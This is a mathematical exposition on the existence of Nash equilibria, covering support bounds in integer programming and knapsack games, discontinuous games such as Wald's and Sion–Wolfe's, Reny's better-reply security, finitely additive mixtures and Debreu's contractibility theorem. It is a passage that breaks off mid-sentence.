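Counting $1$, $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$, and the same powers of $y$, gives a bound of five strategies for each player. But player 1 needs at most two, because $u_2$ depends on $x$ only through $x^2$, and player 2 needs at most four, because $u_1$ involves $y$, $y^2$ and $y^3$. In the computed equilibrium, player 1 chooses −1 with probability 0.553 and otherwise chooses about 0.115, while player 2 always chooses about 0.717.

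These bounds do not depend on how many strategies the players have, so a finer grid does not require them to mix more strategies. This keeps a search for approximate equilibria manageable.

### Quadratic payoffs and the knapsack game

Carvalho and colleagues apply the support bound to integer programming games with payoffs of the form

$$c^p x^p + \sum_k (x^k)^{\mathsf T} Q^p_k\, x^p,$$

where the sum runs over all players, including $p$. If player $p$ controls $n$ variables, they state that $p$ needs to mix at most $1 + n + n(n-1)/2$ strategies. The possible non-constant terms are the $n$ variables, their $n$ squares, and $n(n-1)/2$ products of two different variables. A yes-or-no variable equals its own square, so for such variables the squares add nothing and the printed count is right. For general integers and continuous variables the squares are separate functions. The proof lists them,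 but the printed total appears to leave them out.

The omission matters to the argument even with one variable, where the printed bound is two. Suppose a player chooses 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The average is 1 and the variance is 2/3. A mixture of two integers $a$ and $b$ on either side of 1 that also averages 1 has variance $(1-a)(b-1)$, which is a whole number, so no mixture of two integers preserves both the average and the average square.

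The printed bound still holds. The squares and products of $p$'s own variables appear only in $p$'s own payoff, so each rival's payoff is linear in $x^p$ and, by the sharper count, $n + 1$ strategies are enough.

| Way of counting | Bound for $n$ variables | $n = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| All payoffs, yes-or-no variables | $1 + n + n(n-1)/2$ | 56 |
| All payoffs, general variables | $1 + n + n(n+1)/2$ | 66 |
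| Rivals' payoffs only | $n + 1$ | 11 |

The knapsack game has an even simpler structure. Each player chooses which of $n$ projects to fund within a budget, and player $p$ maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} v^p_i x^p_i + \sum_{k \ne p} \sum_{i=1}^{n} c^p_{k,i}\, x^p_i x^k_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w^p_i x^p_i \le W^p, \quad x^p_i \in \{0,1\}.$$

The first sum is what the projects are worth to $p$ alone, and the second adjusts this for projects that other players also fund. Carvalho and colleagues obtain the bound $n+1$ here too. With 20 projects, a player can have more than a million feasible plans but never needs to mix more than 21 of them.

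In an example from the 2023 tutorial by Carvalho and colleagues, each of two players can take one of two items, or neither. Player 2 gets 3 from the first item and 5 from the second, but loses 5 on the first or 4 on the second if player 1 takes the same item. The game has two pure equilibria, in which the players take different items, and one mixed equilibrium, in which player 1 takes the first item with probability 2/9 and the second with probability 7/9. Player 2 then expects $3 - 10/9 = 17/9$ from the first item and $5 - 28/9 = 17/9$ from the second. Player 2 takes them with probabilities 2/5 and 3/5, which make player 1 indifferent between them too.

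### The circle game

In Example C, player 1 wants to match player 2's point on a circle, and player 2 wants to be a quarter turn ahead. No pure equilibrium exists, but a mixed one is easy to find. Let player 2 choose $q$ or the opposite point $-q$ with probability 1/2 each. If $q$ is ahead of player 1's point by an angle $\delta$, player 1's expected payoff is

$$\tfrac12(2\cos\delta - 2) + \tfrac12(2\cos(\delta + 180^\circ) - 2) = -2.$$

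This is the same for every $\delta$, so player 1 is indifferent between all points of the circle. The same calculation with sines shows that player 2 is indifferent when player 1 mixes two opposite points equally. Any two such mixtures therefore form an equilibrium.

On the circle, player 1's payoff is $2\,p \cdot q - 2$, so it depends on player 2's mixture only through its average position $\bar q$. If $\bar q$ is not the centre, player 1 has a single best response, the point of the circle in the direction of $\bar q$. Player 2's only best response to that point is a quarter turn further on, and player 1 would then want to move. So in equilibrium $\bar q$ must be the centre, and by the same reasoning so must player 1's average position. The equilibria are exactly the pairs of distributions that both average to the centre. Each distribution could be, for example, uniform over the circle or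 over the corners of an inscribed equilateral triangle. Each player gets −2 in every equilibrium, compared with 0 when both can choose the centre.

### Mixtures as predictions

In their 2017 paper, Carvalho and colleagues acknowledge an objection to mixed equilibria. Players have limited computing power, and pure strategies are simpler than distributions over them, so a pure equilibrium may be more plausible when there are many strategies. An airline that has costed one plan for five aircraft and another for eight is unlikely to toss a coin between them. It also has no reason to prefer the equilibrium probabilities to any others, because both plans pay the same.

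Checking that a profile is an equilibrium, whether pure or mixed, requires solving each player's optimisation problem, which can be NP-complete (no known method solves every such problem quickly). The support bounds also keep the number of strategies in each mixture fairly small.

One can also read the probabilities in a mixed equilibrium as the rivals' uncertainty about a firm whose exact costs they do not know. The firm itself may clearly prefer one of its plans, so it need not choose at random. This reading suits markets where firms keep their costs private, though it departs from the usual assumption in these games that everyone knows everyone's payoffs.

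Carvalho, Lodi and Pedroso (2020), in *Computing Nash Equilibria for Integer Programming Games*, treat equilibria as reasonable predictions that can guide policy makers. The 2023 tutorial gives the example of kidney exchanges between countries, where regulators can compare rules by the number of transplants in the resulting equilibria. This usefulness to regulators gives the players no further reason to randomise. A mixed equilibrium may also be a poor guide where pure ones exist. In the tutorial's knapsack game, player 2's expected payoff is 17/9 at the mixed equilibrium, compared with 3 or 5 at the pure ones.

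In Example B, with its two yes-or-no decisions, the mixed equilibrium has each firm choose 1 with probability 1/2. Whatever the draw, one of the firms would then gain by switching, but it cannot do so if both must commit at the same time and cannot reverse the decision. If the firms can revise their choices after seeing the outcome, they are playing a different game, and the original mixed equilibrium no longer predicts where they will end up.

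## Unbounded strategy sets and discontinuous payoffs

Glicksberg's theorem allows strategy sets of any shape, but it requires the sets to be compact and the payoffs to be continuous. If either requirement fails, a game may have no mixed equilibrium.

### Naming the larger integer

Abraham Wald gave the standard example of a game with no Nash equilibrium in 1945. Two players each name a positive integer, and whoever names the larger one wins 1 from the other. If the integers are equal, both players get 0. Payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and they are continuous because every integer is an isolated point. Only compactness is missing, since there is no largest integer.

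Suppose player 2 uses some mixed strategy. The probabilities of 1, 2, 3 and so on add up to 1, so for any $\delta > 0$ there is an integer $m$ that player 2 exceeds with probability at most $\delta$. Player 1 can name $m+1$, which wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ and gives an expected payoff of at least $1-2\delta$. Player 1 can therefore get an expected payoff as close to 1 as desired against any mixed strategy, and by symmetry so can player 2. Both players would have to expect 1 in an equilibrium, which is impossible because their payoffs sum to 0. No $\varepsilon$-equilibrium exists for any $\varepsilon < 1$ either, because at every profile at least one player expects 0 or less and could gain almost 1 by deviating.

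An unbounded strategy set does not prevent an equilibrium from existing when very large choices are unattractive. Suppose each player has a compact set of strategies such that, for any strategy outside it, some strategy inside does at least as well whatever the others choose. Any equilibrium of the game restricted to these compact sets is then an equilibrium of the full game. For example, if the market price is 100 minus total output and production is costly, a firm that makes more than 100 units loses money and would do better making none. If firms produce whole units, the restricted game is finite and Nash's theorem applies.

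A compact strategy set does not guarantee an equilibrium if the payoffs are discontinuous. *Best-Response Equilibrium* (Milchtaich, 2020) describes a game of Ville's in which two players choose numbers from $[0,1]$. The larger number wins, except that 1 loses to every smaller number. Against any mixed strategy, a number below 1 but close enough to it wins with probability arbitrarily close to 1, so the argument for Wald's game applies again.

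### The Sion–Wolfe game

Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published a less obvious example in 1957. Players 1 and 2 choose $x$ and $y$ from $[0,1]$, and player 2's payoff is minus player 1's:

$$u_1(x,y) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } x < y < x + \tfrac12, \\ 0 & \text{if } x = y \text{ or } y = x + \tfrac12, \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Khan and colleagues describe it as a contest over two battlefields. Each player has one unit of force. Player 1 sends $x$ to the first battlefield, player 2 sends $y$, and both send the rest to the second, where player 2 already has an extra half unit. The larger force wins each battlefield. Player 2 wins both when $x < y < x + \tfrac12$. Otherwise, ties aside, each player wins one.

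If a zero-sum game has a mixed equilibrium, the highest expected payoff that player 1 can guarantee equals the lowest to which player 2 can limit player 1. Here the two values are 1/3 and 3/7, so the game has no mixed equilibrium.

Player 1 can guarantee 1/3 by choosing 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. To see that no mixture guarantees more, let $a$ be the probability that player 1 chooses a number below 1/2. If player 2 chooses 1, player 1 gets 1 from numbers below 1/2 and at most 0 from the rest, so expects at most $a$. If player 2 chooses a number just below 1/2, player 1 gets −1 from almost all the numbers below 1/2 and at most 1 from the rest, so expects little more than $1 - 2a$. At least one of $a$ and $1-2a$ is at most 1/3.

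Player 2 can hold player 1 to 3/7 by choosing 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The table gives player 1's payoff from three choices and shows why no mixture holds player 1 to less. In the table, "just below 1/2" means close enough to 1/2 for the given $y$.

| Player 1's choice | $y=0$ | $0<y<\frac12$ | $y=\frac12$ | $\frac12<y<1$ | $y=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
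| just below 1/2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| average with weights 2/7, 1/7, 4/7 | 5/7 | 3/7 | 3/7 | 5/7 | 3/7 |

The weighted average is at least 3/7 for every $y$. So for any mixture player 2 uses, at least one of the three choices gives player 1 an expected payoff of 3/7, or arbitrarily close to it. The gap of 2/21 between 1/3 and 3/7 also rules out epsilon-equilibria for any epsilon below 1/21.

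### Dasgupta and Maskin's conditions

Jumps in payoffs are common in economics. A firm that undercuts its rivals by a penny may take the whole market, and a slightly higher bid can win an auction. In 1986 Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin proved that many such games still have a mixed equilibrium. They assumed compact, convex strategy sets in Euclidean space and bounded payoffs, and added three conditions, which Reny (2020), in *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games*, explains informally:

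- A player who replaces a strategy with a uniform draw from a small enough region around it loses almost nothing, whatever the others do.
- Payoffs jump only along finitely many diagonal lines or surfaces, such as the line on which two firms charge the same price.
- The sum of the players' payoffs never drops suddenly in the limit (it is upper semicontinuous).

If a player spreads a strategy over a small region, the probability of an exact tie with a rival is zero. The player's expected payoff then varies continuously with the rivals' mixtures, even though the payoffs themselves jump. The condition on the sum of payoffs ensures that if one player's payoff drops suddenly in the limit, another player's rises. Under these assumptions, the mixed equilibria of finer and finer grids can converge only to equilibria of the original game.

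Dasgupta and Maskin used convexity for the first condition, since a player at an isolated point has no nearby strategies to spread probability over. The Sion–Wolfe game also violates this condition. Its payoffs sum to zero and jump only along two lines, but against $y = 1$ player 1 gets 0 from choosing 1 and −1 from any number just below it.

Describing the strategy set differently can remove a jump in the payoff. A firm with a fixed cost loses roughly that cost if it produces very little, but loses nothing if it doesn't produce, so its profit jumps at zero output. In the competitive lot-sizing game, a yes-or-no setup variable replaces this jump with a gap in the strategy set. Glicksberg's theorem allows such gaps.

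### Better-reply security

*On the Existence of Pure and Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibria* (Reny, 1999) introduced a more general condition that uses two definitions. Player $i$ can *secure* a payoff $a$ at a profile $x$ if some strategy gives player $i$ at least $a$ whenever the others' strategies are close enough to $x_{-i}$. A list of payoffs $\alpha = (\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_n)$ is a *limit payoff vector* at $x$ if some sequence of profiles converges to $x$ while the players' payoffs converge to $\alpha$.

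> A game is *better-reply secure* if, for every profile $x$ that is not an equilibrium and every limit payoff vector $\alpha$ at $x$, some player $i$ can secure a payoff strictly greater than $\alpha_i$ at $x$.

Every continuous game meets this condition. The only limit payoff vector at $x$ is then $u(x)$, and a deviation that improves on it still does so after the others move slightly. Reny's theorem has two versions:

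> A game has a pure equilibrium if it is better-reply secure, every strategy set is compact and convex, and each player's payoff is bounded and quasi-concave in that player's own strategy.

> *Mixed version.* If every strategy set is compact, every payoff is bounded and measurable, and the mixed extension (the game in which players choose mixed strategies) is better-reply secure, then the original game has a mixed equilibrium.

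The mixed version does not require convex strategy sets, because the set of mixed strategies is always convex. Reny's survey gives a short proof of a slightly stronger result. Suppose no mixed equilibrium exists. Then, by better-reply security, each mixed profile has a neighborhood and a finite list of deviations such that, at every profile in the neighborhood, some deviation on the list is profitable. Because the set of mixed profiles is compact, a single finite list works for all of them. If the players can choose only from this list, the game is finite and has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. No deviation on the list is profitable at that equilibrium, which contradicts how the list was chosen.

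In one price game, two firms with no costs choose prices from 0 to 1. The cheaper firm sells $1-p$ units at its price $p$, and firms with equal prices share the sales. Suppose both charge $p$, strictly between 0 and 1, and let $\pi = p(1-p)$. If nearby price pairs converge to $(p,p)$ and their payoffs also converge, then in the limit either one firm gets all of $\pi$ or each gets half. In either case, at least one firm gets at most $\pi/2$, and it can secure almost $\pi$ by charging slightly less. At every other profile except the equilibrium $(0,0)$, some firm can likewise secure more than its limiting payoff by changing its price.

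A location game in Khan and colleagues' paper is not better-reply secure. Customers are spread evenly over $[0,1]$ and go to the nearer of two shops. Licensing rules confine shop 1 to $[0, 0.8]$ and shop 2 to $[0.8, 1]$. If both choose 0.8, each gets half the customers, but shop 1 would do better just to the left. As shop 1 approaches 0.8 from the left with shop 2 at 0.8, the payoffs converge to $(0.8, 0.2)$. Shop 1 cannot secure more than 0.8, and shop 2 cannot secure more than 0.2, so better-reply security fails. The game has no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies, because 0.8 strictly dominates every other location for shop 2, and shop 1 has no best response to it. The strategy sets are convex and compact and the payoffs are quasi-concave, so the nonexistence is due only to the discontinuity in payoffs.

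### Checking the condition on mixtures

Checking security for pure strategies is not enough to establish that a mixed equilibrium exists. A game is *payoff secure* if each player can secure, at every profile, almost the payoff they get there. Reny notes that a payoff-secure game is better-reply secure if, whenever one player's payoff drops suddenly in the limit, another's rises. Zero-sum games and their mixed extensions always satisfy this last condition. *On the Existence of Equilibria in Discontinuous Games* (Carmona, 2003) shows that the Sion–Wolfe game is payoff secure in pure strategies. When $x = y$, for instance, player 1 gets 0 but can secure a payoff of 1 by switching to strategy 1, or to strategy 0 if both players have chosen 1. Since the game has no mixed equilibrium, Reny's theorem implies that its mixed extension is not payoff secure.

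In 2007, Paulo Monteiro and Frank Page found a stronger condition that can be checked without considering mixed strategies. For each strategy, a player must have a single replacement that does almost as well against every choice by the others, even if they then change their choices slightly. If the sum of payoffs is also upper semicontinuous, a mixed equilibrium exists. In the Sion–Wolfe game, player 1's strategy 0 has no such replacement. No other strategy pays 1 against every $y$ above 1/2, and strategy 0 can't serve as its own replacement because its payoff falls from 0 to −1 when $y$ moves from 1/2 to just below.

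Monteiro and Page's condition works well for price competition with gaps in the allowed prices. Suppose two firms with no costs may charge any price from 0 to 1 except those strictly between 0.6 and 0.7. A quarter of the customers always buy from the first firm, another quarter always buy from the second, and the rest buy from whichever is cheaper, splitting equally on a tie. If each customer buys one unit, a firm that charges $p$ earns $3p/4$ if it is cheaper, $p/2$ if the prices are equal, and $p/4$ if it is more expensive.

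There is no pure equilibrium. If both firms charge the same positive price, either gains by undercutting; even at 0.7, dropping to 0.6 raises its profit from 0.35 to 0.45. If both charge 0, either gains by charging 1. If the prices differ, the firm with the higher price must be charging 1, and the other would then gain by raising its price closer to 1. But a mixed equilibrium exists. A firm can replace its price with a slightly lower one, or keep it if it is 0 or 0.7. Keeping 0.7 is enough because the rival cannot undercut it slightly either. Total profit is continuous because it equals half the lower price plus a quarter of each price.

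Better-reply security is sufficient but not necessary for an equilibrium to exist. *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games* (2026) gives an example in which it fails even with mixed deviations, although the game has a pure equilibrium in which A bids equally on both battlefields and B does anything. At one profile that is not an equilibrium, the limit payoffs are 1 for A and 0 for B. A cannot earn more than 1, and B earns nothing against A's nearby strategies, so neither can secure an improvement.

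In 1990, Leo Simon and William Zame instead let the equilibrium determine how payoffs are divided at a jump. In the location game, $(0.8, 0.8)$ is an equilibrium if shop 1 gets 80% of the customers when both shops are at 0.8. Reny considers this reasonable when nothing in the situation dictates an equal split. Khan and colleagues object that in an auction the tie-breaking rule is part of the game, so changing it changes the game. The objection is convincing when the rules specify what happens in a tie, but less so when an equal split is only the modeller's convention.

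### Finitely additive mixtures

Khan and colleagues leave the payoffs alone and change the definition of a mixed strategy. An ordinary probability distribution is countably additive: if infinitely many events in a sequence are disjoint, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities. A finitely additive distribution on a set $X$ assigns a probability to every subset, with $p(X) = 1$, and needs only to satisfy

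$$p(A \cup B) = p(A) + p(B) \quad \text{for disjoint } A \text{ and } B.$$

Such a distribution can give each integer probability 0 and the set of all integers probability 1. Every finite set then has probability 0, so a player who uses the distribution names a number above any given $m$ with probability 1. This is impossible with an ordinary distribution, and it makes the argument that Wald's game has no equilibrium fail. If both players use such distributions, a player who switches to any particular integer loses with probability 1 and gets a payoff of −1, the lowest possible, so neither player can gain by switching.

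With these mixtures, Khan and colleagues prove, every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium. The strategy sets can be of any kind, and there can even be infinitely many players. For finitely many players the proof goes as follows:

1. Restrict each player to a finite set of strategies. By Nash's theorem, the restricted game has a mixed equilibrium.
2. Enlarge the finite sets so that every strategy eventually belongs to them. No single sequence of finite sets can include every point of an interval, so the proof considers all finite sets together, ordered by inclusion.
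3. Say that distributions converge if the probability they give to every subset converges. With this definition the finitely additive distributions form a compact set, so the equilibria of the finite games have an accumulation point.
4. This kind of convergence also makes the average of every bounded function converge, whether or not the function is continuous. Any given deviation belongs to all large enough finite games and is unprofitable there, so it is unprofitable in the limit.

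Stein's proof of Glicksberg's theorem also uses finite games, but it takes limits in the weak topology, where choosing $1/k$ converges to choosing 0. If the payoff jumps at 0, the payoff from choosing 0 can differ from the limit of the payoffs from choosing $1/k$. A finitely additive limit instead gives every interval $(0, \varepsilon)$ probability 1 and the point 0 probability 0, which amounts to choosing a number "just above 0". In the location game, shop 1 can likewise choose a point just below 0.8. If shop 2 chooses 0.8, this is an equilibrium in which shop 1 gets 0.8 and shop 2 gets 0.2.

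When the Sion–Wolfe game is restricted to finite strategy sets, the result depends on which player can get closer to 1/2 from below. Khan and colleagues find that player 1 gets 2/5 if both players choose from the same large finite set, and 1/3 if player 2's set contains a number closer to 1/2. The same calculation gives 3/7 if player 1's set contains the closer number. The original game's two values, 1/3 and 3/7, are therefore the results of giving one player a finer grid near 1/2 than the other.

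### Objections to finite additivity

One long-standing objection to finitely additive distributions is that the expected payoff can depend on the order of integration. With ordinary distributions and bounded payoffs, Fubini's theorem ensures that averaging over player 1's choice first gives the same expected payoff as averaging over player 2's first. In Wald's game, averaging over player 1's integer first gives an expected payoff of 1, because player 1 wins with probability 1 against any fixed integer. Averaging over player 2's integer first gives −1.

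Khan and colleagues avoid choosing an order by making the joint distribution of all the players' choices part of the equilibrium. When this distribution is a limit of equilibria of finite games, the limit determines the payoffs, and the players' choices remain independent because products of probabilities converge. The same distribution applies to the equilibrium and to any deviation from it.

This makes the payoffs well defined, but the players' separate mixtures no longer determine them. When the players mix independently, their mixtures determine the probability that player 1's integer is even and player 2's is odd, but not the probability that player 1's is larger. In Wald's game, the same pair of mixtures can give player 1 any payoff from −1 to 1. If we allow only limits of equilibria of finite games, the possible payoffs are −1, 0 and 1, depending on whose finite list contains the larger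 integer. The theorem guarantees an equilibrium but does not determine who wins. The definition also considers only deviations to pure strategies. The losing player might want to switch to a mixture over still larger integers, but the payoff from doing so is undefined without a further limit.

Another objection is that nobody could draw an integer from a distribution that gives each integer probability 0. Khan and colleagues interpret the mixture as an approximation to play in large finite games, and they argue that an infinite game is incomplete until the modeller says which finite games it represents. This interpretation works well for the location game, where finer grids all lead to the same payoffs. In Wald's game, the modeller still has to decide which finite lists of integers the players have.

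The new definition does not change the possible equilibrium payoffs in games where Glicksberg's theorem applies, including bounded integer programming games with continuous payoffs. In those games, every finitely additive equilibrium has a corresponding ordinary equilibrium that gives each continuous function the same average and each player the same payoff. When payoffs are discontinuous, the new definition can add equilibria even to a game that already has an ordinary one. In one of Khan and colleagues' examples, the only ordinary equilibrium gives each player 4, while a finitely additive one gives each player 6.

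Milchtaich's best-response equilibrium also uses finitely additive mixtures, but its definition uses only the expected payoffs of pure strategies against the others' mixtures, which must be well defined. For every ε > 0, a player's mixture must give probability 0 to the set of pure strategies whose expected payoff is more than ε below the supremum. The mixture describes what others believe about the player, so nobody has to draw a strategy from it. In one such equilibrium of the Sion–Wolfe game, player 1 chooses 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3, while player 2 chooses just below 1/2 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. Player 1's payoff is 1/3.

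The definition does not require the players' overall expected payoffs to exist, which leads to odd results in price competition. Two firms that both charge just below the monopoly price are in a best-response equilibrium, because any specific price below the monopoly price would almost certainly undercut the rival. Each firm evaluates its prices as if it could have nearly the whole monopoly profit, though their combined profit cannot exceed it. Khan and colleagues criticise the concept for this. Their own definition excludes the case because the firms' expected profits cannot total more than the monopoly profit, so at least one firm gets half of it or less and would gain by switching to a specific price slightly below the monopoly price.

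A best-response equilibrium also need not exist, even with bounded payoffs. In Milchtaich's three-player example, each player $i$ chooses a number $s_i$ strictly between 0 and 1. Players 1 and 2 want their numbers to be as small as possible, and player 3 receives the smaller of $s_2/s_1$ and 1. Players 1 and 2 must both choose "just above 0", but their mixtures do not determine the ratio of the two numbers. Player 3's expected payoff is 0 in one order of integration and 1 in the other, so it is not well defined. Under Khan and colleagues' definition, the game has an equilibrium because the joint distribution determines the ratio.

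## Connected strategy sets that are not convex

When strategy sets are compact and payoffs are continuous, an equilibrium always exists if players can randomise. If they cannot, guaranteeing an equilibrium requires further conditions, but the strategy sets do not always have to be convex.

### An L-shaped strategy set

Suppose a firm has one production line that can make up to one unit of product X or up to one unit of product Y, but not both. Its strategies are the pairs $(x, y)$ with $0 \le x, y \le 1$ and $xy = 0$. These pairs form an L, with two segments that meet at $(0,0)$, where the firm makes nothing. The L is not convex, because it contains $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ but not their midpoint $(1/2, 1/2)$.

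The number $t = y - x$ identifies each of these strategies, running from −1 at $(1,0)$ through 0 at the corner to 1 at $(0,1)$. This mapping is one-to-one and continuous in both directions, so it straightens the L into the interval $[-1,1]$ without changing any payoff. For an equilibrium to exist, it is therefore enough, by the Debreu–Glicksberg–Fan theorem, that the firm's payoff is continuous and never rises after falling as the firm moves along the L.

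Let the second player be a regulator who chooses $r$ from $[-1,1]$, which raises the profit on each unit of X by $r$ and lowers it on each unit of Y by $r$. The regulator wants to favour whichever product the firm is not making, so its payoff is $-(r - (y-x))^2$. If both products would otherwise break even, the firm earns $r(x-y) = -rt$, which is linear in $t$. The theorem applies, and the only equilibrium is at the corner, with $r = 0$.

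Now let every unit of either product earn an extra $m > 0$, so that the firm's payoff is

$$m(x+y) + r(x-y).$$

This is still linear in $x$ and $y$, but along the path it equals $m|t| - rt$, which is not concave in $t$. If $r > 0$, the firm makes only X, and the regulator then wants $r = -1$. If $r < 0$, the firm makes only Y, and the regulator then wants $r = 1$. If $r = 0$, the firm's only best responses are the two ends of the L, and at either end the regulator wants to change $r$. There is therefore no pure equilibrium, however small $m$ is, although the firm can gain only $m$ by leaving the corner when $r = 0$. If the firm could divide its line between the products, $(1/2, 1/2)$ with $r = 0$ would be an equilibrium.

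Both versions of the game have the same strategy sets, but the equilibrium disappears when the firm's best responses split into two separate points.

Some connected sets cannot be straightened into convex ones. If the firm can make any one of three products, its strategy set is three segments that share an endpoint. Removing that endpoint leaves three pieces, whereas removing a point from a convex set never leaves more than two, so no continuous relabelling makes this set convex. A theorem that covers it cannot rely on straight segments.

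### Contractible and acyclic sets

A non-empty set $Z$ is contractible if it can shrink continuously to one of its points without leaving $Z$. Formally, there is a point $z_0$ in $Z$ and a continuous function $H$ from $[0,1] \times Z$ to $Z$ with

$$H(0,z) = z \quad \text{and} \quad H(1,z) = z_0 \quad \text{for every } z \in Z.$$

Every non-empty convex set is contractible, because $H(t,z) = (1-t)z + tz_0$ moves each point along a segment to $z_0$. The same formula works for the L and the three-product set if $z_0$ is the corner, since the segment from any point to the corner stays in the set. A circle and a ring are not contractible.

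A set is acyclic if it has the same homology, an algebraic description of pieces and holes, as a single point. Roughly, this means the set is in one piece and has no holes of any dimension. A hollow sphere is not acyclic, because it encloses a cavity. All contractible sets are acyclic, but some acyclic sets are not contractible under the version of homology that Górniewicz uses for set-valued maps in *Homological Methods in Fixed Point Theory of Multivalued Mappings*. An example is the curve $y = \sin(1/x)$ for $0 < x \le 1$, together with the vertical segment it approaches. This set is not contractible, because no path within it joins the curve to the segment.

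Samuel Eilenberg and Deane Montgomery showed in 1946 that Kakutani's theorem needs only acyclic sets:

> *Eilenberg–Montgomery theorem.* Let $Z$ be a compact, acyclic absolute neighbourhood retract. Let $\varphi$ assign to each point $z$ of $Z$ a non-empty, acyclic subset $\varphi(z)$ of $Z$, and suppose that $\varphi$ has a closed graph. Then some $z^*$ in $Z$ satisfies $z^* \in \varphi(z^*)$.

A compact set in Euclidean space is an absolute neighbourhood retract if some continuous map sends an open region around the set onto it while keeping every point of the set fixed. This rules out sets that are too irregular at small scales. In 1950 Edward Begle replaced this requirement with a weaker condition on small-scale shape. Kakutani's theorem follows from either result, since compact convex sets meet all the conditions.

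Debreu called Kakutani's convexity assumptions "irrelevant" and noted that the two later theorems also originated in economics. Economists nevertheless made little use of this kind of mathematics. McLennan (1988), in *Selected Topics in the Theory of Fixed Points*, attributed this largely to the mathematics' origins in algebraic topology, which few economists had studied.

### Debreu's theorem

Debreu used these results in his 1952 paper. He called a set a polyhedron if a one-to-one map, continuous in both directions, can turn it into a finite union of convex hulls of finite sets of points. The L, a disc and a circle are all polyhedra. Rivals' choices may limit a player's options, so $A_i(s_{-i})$ denotes the set of strategies in $S_i$ that player $i$ may use against $s_{-i}$.

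> *Debreu's theorem (1952).* For every player $i$, let $S_i$ be a contractible polyhedron, let $A_i(s_{-i})$ be non-empty for every $s_{-i}$, and let $A_i$ have a closed graph. Let $u_i$ be continuous on that graph, and let the highest payoff available to $i$ in $A_i(s_{-i})$ be a continuous function of $s_{-i}$. If the set of best responses in $A_i(s_{-i})$ is contractible for every $i$ and every $s_{-i}$, the game has a pure equilibrium.

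In an ordinary game $A_i(s_{-i})$ is always the whole of $S_i$, and the highest available payoff is automatically continuous. The conditions then require only that the strategy sets are contractible polyhedra, the payoffs are continuous and the best-response sets are contractible.

The proof follows the classical one. A product of contractible sets is contractible, because all the factors can be contracted at the same time, so both the set of profiles and the combined best-response sets are contractible. The combined map has a closed graph by continuity, so it has a fixed point by the Eilenberg–Montgomery theorem.

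Debreu noted that absolute retracts can replace the polyhedra, but some such condition is necessary. In 1953 Shin'ichi Kinoshita constructed a compact, contractible set in three-dimensional space with a continuous map to itself that has no fixed point. Any set $S$ with such a map $f$ gives a game without a pure equilibrium. Let two players choose $s_1$ and $s_2$ from $S$, with payoffs

$$u_1 = -\|s_1 - s_2\|^2, \qquad u_2 = -\|s_2 - f(s_1)\|^2.$$

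The unique best responses are $s_1 = s_2$ and $s_2 = f(s_1)$, so an equilibrium would be a fixed point of $f$.

The circle game has this form, with $f$ a quarter turn. Its payoffs are continuous, its best-response sets are single points, and a circle is a polyhedron. The game does not contradict Debreu's theorem because a circle is not contractible.

Some games on a circle do have a pure equilibrium. Kosowsky (2023) proves in *Nash Equilibrium Existence without Convexity* that one exists if every strategy set is a compact, connected Euclidean neighbourhood retract and every best-response map is null-homotopic, meaning it can be continuously deformed into a constant map. On a circle with unique best responses, the null-homotopy condition means that when the rival goes once round, the player's best response makes no net turn.

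For two players, let $F(\theta)$ be the angle that player 1 chooses in response to player 2's best response to $\theta$. If $F$ makes no net turns, it is a continuous function that repeats every 360 degrees, so it is bounded. Then $F(\theta) - \theta$ is positive for very negative $\theta$ and negative for very large $\theta$, so it is zero somewhere in between, which gives an equilibrium. In the circle game, $F(\theta) = \theta + 90°$ makes a net turn, and the difference is always 90 degrees, so there is no equilibrium.

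### Checking the best-response sets

Debreu's theorem is hard to apply in practice because it requires best-response sets to be contractible. We can often read quasi-concavity off the formula for a payoff, but to check contractibility we may have to solve a player's optimisation problem against every possible choice by the rivals. The condition fails if even one of those choices leaves the player with exactly two best responses.

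Such a tie must occur when a player's best response lies in one part of the strategy set against some rival choices and in another part against others, with worse strategies in between. The two parts tie somewhere between the first kind of rival choice and the second. In the firm's game, the tie at $r = 0$ remains when $m$ changes slightly.

This can happen even when the strategy set is convex, as in the earlier game of the seeker and the hider. *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (2011) gives another example. Its players are restricted to a convex set of policies, and against an even mixture, either of two actions is a best response but an even mixture of the two is not.

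A fixed point may still exist despite a few exceptions if there are enough dimensions. For maps on an $n$-dimensional ball, *An extension of Brouwer’s fixed-point theorem to nonacyclic, set valued functions* (1974) shows that a fixed point exists if the set of points with disconnected values has dimension at most $n-2$, with stricter limits for values that have holes. These limits are the best possible. In the firm's game, the profiles $(t, r)$ fill a square, so $n = 2$ and only isolated exceptions are allowed. The best responses split along the whole line $r = 0$, so the theorem does not apply.

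Several conditions do secure contractible best-response sets:

- *A unique best response.* A single point is contractible. On a non-convex set, however, strict concavity of the formula does not guarantee uniqueness. On the L, the strictly concave payoff $-(x-1)^2 - (y-1)^2$ has its maximum at both ends.
- *Connected best responses on a branching set.* If a strategy set consists of finitely many segments joined without loops, like the three-product set, every closed, connected part of it is contractible. It is then enough that the best responses are in one piece.
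- *A change of coordinates.* If new coordinates, continuous in both directions, turn a best-response set into a convex set, the original set is contractible. The coordinates may differ for each choice by the rivals, since Debreu's condition concerns one best-response set at a time.

*Convex Markov Games* (Gemp, Haupt and colleagues, 2024) uses different coordinates in this way. In these games, players move through a finite set of states, and a policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A player's payoff is concave in the discounted frequencies with which they take each action in each state, and need not be a sum of rewards. When the other players' policies are fixed, the possible frequencies satisfy linear constraints, so the best frequencies form a convex set. But recovering a policy from the frequencies involves dividing by how often the player visits each state, so the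 set of best policies may not be convex.

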